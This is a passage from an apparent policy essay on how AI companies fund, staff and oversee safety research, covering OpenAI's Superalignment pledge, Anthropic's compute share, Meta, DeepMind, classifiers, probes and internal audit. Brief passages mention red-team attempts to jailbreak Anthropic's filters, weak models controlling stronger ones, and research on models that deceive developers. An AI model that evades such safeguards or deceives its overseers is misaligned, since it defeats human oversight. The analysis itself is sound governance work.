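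The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share of the compute. One source said instead that the team had been short of compute from the start. In both accounts, the team had to bargain for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised it.

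Kahn's sources were anonymous, which makes their accounts harder to check, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Some had good reason to stay anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike said much the same as they did, under his own name, when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

According to Tech Brew, a later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That was far below what most people had expected. OpenAI could technically still have kept its promise by delivering most of the compute in the fourth year, but it ended the team after ten months.

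After US senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it had always been meant to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But people in and around the company had generally understood the compute to be for Superalignment. A company-wide promise is also much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count the testing and filtering that any product needs before release.

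### After Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The company then told the roughly 25 people left on their team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more work on the models OpenAI was developing at the time and less on theories about controlling much more powerful ones. If he was right, the reorganisation probably shifted the research toward nearer-term problems as well as changing the researchers' place in the company.

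Moving the safety researchers into OpenAI's main research group may have had advantages. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for doing this instead of keeping them "cloistered", but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside the people training the next model can learn about its problems early and get solutions into it. But the same managers now divide processors between safety experiments and the model, and they will have to explain any delay to the model.

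Less than ten days after the team ended, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. It had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (Fortune, 2024). That September it became a permanent oversight committee of the board, with the power to delay a model's release if it considers the model dangerous. This power does not give researchers any processors to test whether a model is dangerous.

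OpenAI also set up a small Mission Alignment team in September 2024, but disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Other staff test new models for dangerous abilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override that group, which suggests they still had that power at the time.

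OpenAI also lost many of the people it would have needed to continue the old team's work. Fortune (2024) reported that those who had left by August 2024 included the co-founder John Schulman and several safety researchers, among them Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Researchers with scarce skills can leave when they don't get processors, and their departure then makes the team's small allocation look more reasonable.

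### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic does safety research in several groups. Some study how to train models to behave well, others try to understand what happens inside them, and others run the safeguards that screen users' requests. The company's leaders decide how much funding each group gets, so anyone with the power to replace those leaders can influence that funding.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters put to shareholders, the seven founders will jointly hold 50.1%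 of the votes through a special share.

These rules affect who runs the company but do not reserve money or processors for safety. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right, the size of the safety budget depends mainly on what the founders want.

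Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how the company used its processors. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research carried out largely by AI systems took about 12%.

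This figure is more informative than OpenAI's promise because it describes compute the company actually used. But it covers only eight days, and a single large training run could raise or lower the share. It also leaves out the processors that serve customers, so safety work took less than 6% of the company's total compute.

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If all of that had gone on compute, and the July figure was typical, compute for safety research would have cost about $580 million in those six months. The true figure is probably lower, because R&D spending also includes salaries, so $580 million is a rough ceiling on the cost of safety compute. It does not include safety researchers' pay.

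The same securities filing gives investors a different impression of the company's priorities. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound like a normal company. A company selling shares has a reason to do this. It also has a reason to emphasise safety to governments and recruits, so neither kind of statement is a good substitute for spending figures.

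Publications offer another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts had fallen steadily. The article suggests this may be because the company's product teams had begun to publish more. If a company publishes ten safety papers and ten others in one year, then ten safety papers and thirty others in the next, the safety share falls from 50% to 25% without any cut in safety research.

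### Google DeepMind's accounts

Google DeepMind's safety researchers work mainly inside the research lab, which grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014. In early 2024 the lab brought much of their work together in an AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan. The lab has since taken over the team that makes Google's Gemini app, so its safety teams are now closer to a major product. The lab has not disclosed how it divides its staff and processors between safety and other research.

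The accounts of DeepMind Technologies, a British company, show that it earns its revenue by doing research for other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. In 2020 its revenue roughly tripled to £826 million, and it reported its first profit, of about £44 million.

This doesn't necessarily mean that business-unit contracts fund the lab, because Alphabet owns both the buyer and the seller and can set the price. Companies in this position often charge each other the cost of the work plus a fixed percentage. For example, if the lab spends £1 billion and charges its costs plus 5%, its revenue is £1.05 billion and its profit is £50 million. If it then spends another £200 million on work that no product uses, its revenue rises to £1.26 billion and its profit to £60 million.

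A higher profit therefore does not necessarily mean that Google's product groups found the research more useful. The accounts also do not show whether the managers of Search or YouTube could refuse to pay or ask for different research. They cover a British legal entity, whereas Google DeepMind has, since 2023, included Google's former Brain team, which was based mostly in the United States.

The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a model's release without its executives' agreement. The Institute's reviewers gave the lab a C overall and a D for its approach to the most extreme risks.

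### Meta moves its staff into product groups

In November 2023, Meta broke up its central Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Most of its members joined the group developing generative AI products, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

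Of the changes at these four companies, this one is most like the old practice of moving a central lab's scientists into the business units. A manager about to release a chatbot has good reason to want staff who can stop it from insulting people. But the manager, like the head of any business unit, has less reason to pay for work on a harm that would appear mainly in another group's product, or several years later.

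This arrangement also creates a conflict of interest that the central team had to a lesser degree. When a safety researcher recommends delaying a launch, the person in charge of that launch may also decide her pay and how many processors she gets. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens at Meta, and the company has not disclosed how much it spends on safety research or how much compute the researchers receive.

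Meta has since reorganised its AI groups several times, so its safety staff may no longer work where they did in 2023. The company rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking, partly because it published a more detailed safety framework, but it still got an F for its approach to extreme risks.

Smaller or newer companies organize safety work differently. Alibaba Cloud divides it between the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's xAI.

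### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024), the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted spending on safety to be comparable with spending on making AI more capable, and noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

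Six per cent of compute is far less than a third, but the two figures measure different things. A company could spend a third of its salary budget on safety researchers and give them 6% of its processors. It could also meet a compute target without funding any additional safety research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 4% for other research, mainly on safety. Safety therefore gets about 6% of the company's research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. The first and last rows of the table come from their proposal, and the middle two show other ways to reach a third.

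| | Capabilities research | Safety research | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Safety grows, capabilities stay the same | 64 | 32 | 33% |
| Capabilities shrink, safety stays the same | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| Larsen and Dean's reallocation | 19 | 11 | 37% |

The second row would need another 28% of the company's compute. In the example, customers, safeguards and idle processors together account for only about 30%, so the company would have to turn away nearly all its customers. In the third row, the safety team gets nothing new, and the company does less of the research that creates the need for safety work.

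Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027, mainly to slow AI development. The plan would nearly triple the compute for safety research, but most of the processors it frees would serve customers. They estimate that it would delay a period of extremely rapid AI progress by about a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster without further measures.

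A fixed share is easy to check, like the older companies' rule of spending a constant share of sales on research, but nobody has shown that a third is the right amount. There may not be enough trained safety researchers to use that much funding well, at least at first. The best argument for a minimum is probably that managers competing to release products have strong reasons to spend too little on safety.

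IFP, a research group in Washington, proposes a rule that would give companies an incentive to move compute and staff to safety research, or to new uses of existing AI, if AI systems begin to automate AI research in ways that pass a stated threshold of risk. This would avoid imposing a large cost before it is necessary, but the safety team would have to absorb many new processors and people quickly, perhaps just when mistakes would do the most harm.

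### What regulators and outside reviewers ask for

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most direct official attempt to ensure that safety teams have adequate resources. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree that their governing bodies will oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources. The code lists staff, money, information and compute as separate resources. A company like the invented one above, with well-paid researchers but no processors for them, would have trouble arguing that it had met this commitment.

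But the code does not say how much is appropriate, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A regulator who receives a complaint about a denied compute request would have to decide whether the experiment was necessary to manage a risk, which is much harder than checking a percentage.

California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to disclose how much they spend on safety. A company can therefore comply with a carefully written framework even if the team behind it is small.

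The Future of Life Institute does not include spending among its 37 indicators either. The indicators cover technical safety research and support for outside researchers, and the institute also sends companies nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The indicators and questions can show whether a company publishes good work, but they are less useful for spotting a company that has stopped paying for research that would have been published two years later.

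### Counting and checking compute

Anthropic argues that compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify, as Mike Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Processors sit in data centres, use a lot of electricity and come from few suppliers. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check its figures.

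Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, wants all the leading companies to do something similar. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), he proposes regular reports that divide compute into uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Auditors would have to check that the processors they can see are doing what the company reported, and that the company has no other processors elsewhere. With reports like these, OpenAI's staff and the public could have seen within months how much compute Superalignment was getting.

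The hardest part may be agreeing on what counts as safety research. OpenAI's earlier alignment team trained models on human feedback, which makes them less likely to produce harmful answers and also more useful to customers. If a company had to spend a third of its budget on safety, it could meet much of the target by relabeling work like this.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield try to prevent capabilities research from being relabelled as safety research. They count doubtful cases as capabilities research because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that does not. This makes relabelling harder, but it could also discourage useful safety research. A team that has to improve a model's reasoning to study how it deceives people might lose its protected status.

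A safety team's share of computing power also depends on how fast its processors are. If a team gets 20% of a company's processors, but they are old ones that work a third as fast as the rest, it has less than 8% of the company's computing power. If The New Yorker was right that Superalignment got the oldest hardware, counting only processors would have overstated the team's share of computing power.

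## Where the comparison with industrial labs holds for AI safety and where it fails

AI companies seem to fund most of their safety research centrally, so an old criticism of central labs may also apply to them, that researchers with a secure budget can produce work nobody uses. In 2023, Meta instead moved most of its responsible-AI staff into product groups. The experience of older industrial labs gives some support to both approaches. But parts of that experience are a poor guide, because an AI company has only a few products, replaces its models every few months, and can harm people who never bought anything from it.

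### What a product group's money can buy

A safety team that has to sell its work to a product group soon learns when the next model ships, how much a safeguard may cost to run and how many harmless requests it can block before customers complain. General Electric's researchers learned their businesses' critical paths for the same reason. A product group that has paid for a method also has a reason to use it, and most safety methods protect people only once they are in a released model. At StarCo, less of the engineers' work reached products after the company moved them away from its business units.

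Teams without a product have described the opposite problem. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One had been on a team with its own managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product", so the team had to find products to work on. Others spent much of their time getting to know product teams, and often ended up working with whoever was interested in ethics. One product team did not give the ethics staff access to the version of the system that customers would use, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its output.

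Staff in product or engineering groups knew more about upcoming products and could plan around them. They also learned which research was unusable. Much academic work on fairness, for example, assumes that a company knows its users' race or sex, which it often doesn't.

### Two methods that reached users

Two recent safeguards against using chatbots to do serious harm show what it takes to get a safety method into use.

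The first is Google's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second AI model check every request may double the cost of running the chatbot. A probe is a much smaller program that analyzes internal calculations the chatbot has already made, so it adds almost nothing to the cost.

Probes that worked on short requests failed on long ones. Suppose a probe scores each word, and positive scores indicate an attack. In a document of 10,000 words, 20 words score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, so a probe that uses the average lets the request through. One of the new designs relies on the highest scores, so harmless text doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. Training the older designs on long documents would also have helped, but it would have multiplied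 the training cost by more than ten.

The researchers then combined a probe with a full AI model, which judged only the roughly 8% of requests that were difficult for the probe. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty was wide. In setting the probes' thresholds, the researchers gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests, which would probably worry a product manager most. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but it did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their requests until one gets through.

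All seven researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and in their acknowledgements they credit a separate group, Gemini Introspection, with adding the probes to the product. So they needed help from the team that ran the safeguard but did not have to belong to it. The researchers also had real user traffic, with personal details removed, to test for false alarms. A central lab can arrange this kind of cooperation without asking the product group to pay.

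The second safeguard, from Anthropic, is a pair of filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one for what the user writes and one for what the model answers. The researchers trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a version that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Filters that need little computation check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to filters that need more, so the system uses a fortieth of the computation of a single large filter. It refused about one in 2,000 requests in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, no single attack got it to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

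In both cases, researchers put a lot of effort into cost and false alarms, which matter more in a product than in a scientific journal. This supports the argument that safety researchers need to understand the product. It is weaker evidence that the product group should pay them, since neither paper compares the work with what the same people would have done with different funding.

The two safeguards also deal with harms that current models can cause, so a product group had an obvious reason to want them. But Kramár and colleagues trace the simplest probes to research published in 2016, years before Gemini existed, when no chatbot business could have commissioned that work. Companies are also more likely to publish a paper about a safeguard they adopted than about one they dropped, so these cases are weak evidence of how often safety research reaches a product.

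### What happened to responsible-AI staff

There is more evidence on staff who work on responsible AI, a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and some kinds of safety. Researchers have interviewed hundreds of these staff, who have depended on product teams for years.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven of the interviewees were volunteering time outside their official jobs. Those in product teams often had to report their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, even when these had little to do with the work. Companies most commonly judged interviewees on whether they delivered something that brought in revenue.

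A few years later, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) described something close to a business-unit contract. When nobody had set aside money to replace a flawed dataset or test a model for bias, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay from its project budget. They had to present their work as something the team already wanted. One interviewee said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down, but he never saw any while he was there.

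This approach works for problems that also make the product worse, such as a chatbot that invents facts. It works badly when a problem affects few users or fixing it reduces sales. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a product team resisted a plan to promote better local civic content on a social media platform because this "little sliver of content" would not affect the team's main targets. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work started if fairness would hurt the product and there was no legal risk.

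*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2023, people often tested for bias only when they happened to notice a problem or the press reported one. Later studies found more regular procedures, specialised jobs and widely used software tools. But more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams or model developers, and had time only for superficial tests.

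These findings resemble what General Electric's researchers said about working for the business units after 1986. The evidence also has a similar weakness, because it comes mostly from interviews with the people who wanted more support. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. The comparison with safety teams is also loose, because checking an advertising system for bias is a different job from studying whether a future model might deceive its developers.

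Working close to the product does not guarantee cooperation either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study at one technology organisation that began as an attempt to improve the organisation's responsible AI templates, checklists and audits. The researchers decided that resistance from the people meant to use them was a more pressing problem.

### Future models and unwelcome findings

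The first argument for central funding is that some safety research has no customer yet, such as work on how to supervise a model that is much better than any human at writing software, or how to tell whether a model is hiding something. The group that sells today's chatbot might eventually benefit from this research, but it is busy preparing a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams usually planned in periods of two weeks to three months, and repeatedly put off ethics work that took longer. A safety team that depended on such a group for money would probably spend most of its time on filters and very little on the next generation of models.

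A second worry is that a product group could stop funding research that produces unwelcome results. A researcher who expects this might avoid questions likely to produce such results, even if nobody tells her to. The worry is plausible, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a product group cancelling safety research because it disliked a finding.

The closest evidence is of product teams ignoring findings. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release, at a company with well-defined release procedures, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team accepted stricter limits elsewhere but kept the disputed feature, which it considered a selling point. Neither product team needed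 to cut anyone's funding, because each had the final say over its product.

Central funding gives only partial protection. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs when their companies cut costs, and one said that powerful people's whims could wipe out a team's work "overnight". OpenAI's Superalignment team reported to the top of the company and lasted ten months. A head office might tolerate bad news about one product because it has others to protect, but this is less likely when the bad news is about a model that nearly all of the company's revenue depends on.

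### One main product and a new model every few months

Much of the case for central research at older companies was that no single business unit would pay for work that also helped the others. An AI company may sell a chatbot, a programming tool and model access for other businesses, but it usually runs all of them on the same few models, so a safeguard built into a model protects every product that uses it. If a single group is responsible for the model, it gets most of the company's benefit from the research, which largely removes the problem of units waiting for one another to pay.

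If a safety team has only one possible customer within the company, it can't replace that customer if the contract isn't renewed, and the customer knows this when it asks for changes to a report.

Frequent releases may also give the manager of an AI model less reason to fund long research projects. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a two-year project would span six or seven releases. A manager at General Electric might have paid for such a project in the hope of using it in the next turbine, but the manager of one AI model would be paying for research that helps whoever builds its sixth successor.

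Fast releases have advantages for researchers too. An AI company can add a new filter to a model that everyone reaches over the internet, whereas AT&T had old telephones to replace. Researchers can quickly learn whether their method works with real users, and if a product group rejects it, they get another chance in a few months.

### Benefits to people outside the company

Head office can take into account the benefits that one business unit brings to another, but it has much less reason to pay for benefits to people outside the company. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 3 to the product group, 7 to the company as a whole and 60 to everyone, including the company. The product group would refuse to pay for it, and so would a head office that cared only about profit, so moving the budget from one to the other would not change the decision.

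Some of the older labs' research also helped outsiders, and AT&T lost interest in it once rivals could use the results. The problem is probably worse in safety, because preventing an AI-assisted attack mainly benefits the people it would have hurt, and few of them are likely to be paying the company for protection. Competitors also benefit. Google and Anthropic both ended up with probes that need little compute, backed by filters that need more, and Kramár and colleagues offered their work as a case study for other developers. This is good for the public but gives the company that paid for the research less of an advantage.

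Companies have selfish reasons to pay for safety, such as avoiding lawsuits, protecting their reputations and keeping customers who want reliable products. Some may also care about the public for its own sake. But Gomez and colleagues warn that competition can speed up releases and reduce investment in safety. A government could make up the difference by paying part of the cost. In the example, a grant covering about 88% of the cost would leave the company paying 1.2 for something worth 7 to it. However, nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a disaster that may never happen, and companies applying for grants would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

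### When a rule requires adoption

In the older companies, a business unit could usually decide whether to use a lab's invention, so its willingness to pay was some evidence of whether it would use the result. But an AI company can order a product group to use a safety method, and a government can require the company to use it.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to deciding whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable, basing their decision to develop or release it on the answer, and putting appropriate safeguards in place (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, reproduced on an unofficial website). Signing is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to take effect in August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

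Legal requirements were the most effective argument for the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. One said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. A safety team backed by such a requirement needs a product group's money less to get its methods adopted, which removes one of the main reasons for accepting the money.

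But rules can narrow the work much as business-unit money does. Some interviewees said their teams had moved to legal compliance and had little time left to make systems easier to understand or give users more control. A rule may also produce a safeguard that exists mainly on paper. According to Deng and colleagues, studies of regulated fields such as finance and health care found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do them.

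A method can also be bad even when people are ordered to use it. Before a series of public demonstrations, one company introduced a list of blocked words that broke some of its other systems. Someone who knew the products might have prevented this, so even a team that can rely on a rule needs regular contact with the people who have to follow it.

### Internal audit as a second model

Industrial research mostly served the business units, but a safety team may also have to tell a product group that its model is not ready. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every AI company should publicly name who can stop a model's training or release, not just who can recommend stopping it. It compares this to a rocket launch, where any one station can hold the countdown without having to win an argument. Bell Labs' inspectors had a similar power over Western Electric, which could not remove a difficult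 inspector by cutting his budget because the license contract fee paid for him.

OpenAI's safety framework gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, both the final decision and responsibility for funding additional safeguards, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under this arrangement, central funding would not make a safety team independent, because the person who controls the money also decides whether to release the model.

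Companies have long dealt with this problem in their finances by using internal auditors, who work for the company but do not answer to the departments whose accounts they examine. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board approves the auditors' mandate, and their authority comes from reporting to it directly. They should have unrestricted access to records, staff and property. The auditors at Wisconsin ETF (2024), a state pension agency, also asked its board to help evaluate their director and set the director's pay. Otherwise, a manager who disliked an audit could punish the director for it.

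*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this to AI using a common division of responsibility for risk. Product staff manage the risks of what they build. Specialists in areas such as security and law help them, but also monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors take no part in the work and tell the board whether everyone else is managing risk properly.

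Many safety researchers seem to belong with the specialists, whose job combines service and criticism. A researcher might help a product team reduce a filter's false alarms and also advise against the product's launch. The team could reasonably pay for the work on the filter, since it can judge whether the filter has improved. But it should not be able to cut her pay or her access to processors because she advised against the launch. Giving the two tasks to different people would make this easier to prevent, although the critic might then know less about the product.

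An internal auditor would do neither task and would not invent new safety methods, but she could check whether researchers had run the tests the company promised, whether managers had overruled them, and whether a team had received the computing power set aside for it.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between auditing how a company makes decisions, the systems around a model (such as access controls), and the model itself. Auditing how a company makes decisions is relatively cheap and stays useful for a long time. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release, and produces results that soon go out of date. At one release every 110 days, a yearly audit would miss about two models out of three.

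Independence from the product group may also be easier to achieve than independence from the company's leaders. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and reporting to a board helps only if its members are willing to challenge the chief executive. Financial auditors can point to accepted accounting rules when a manager disagrees with them, but AI auditors have few settled standards, so a manager can more easily dismiss a bad result as a matter of opinion.

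To repeat a safety test themselves, the auditors would also need computing time. A board could approve their budget and guarantee their salaries, but if they had to ask the head of research for that time, he could still refuse.
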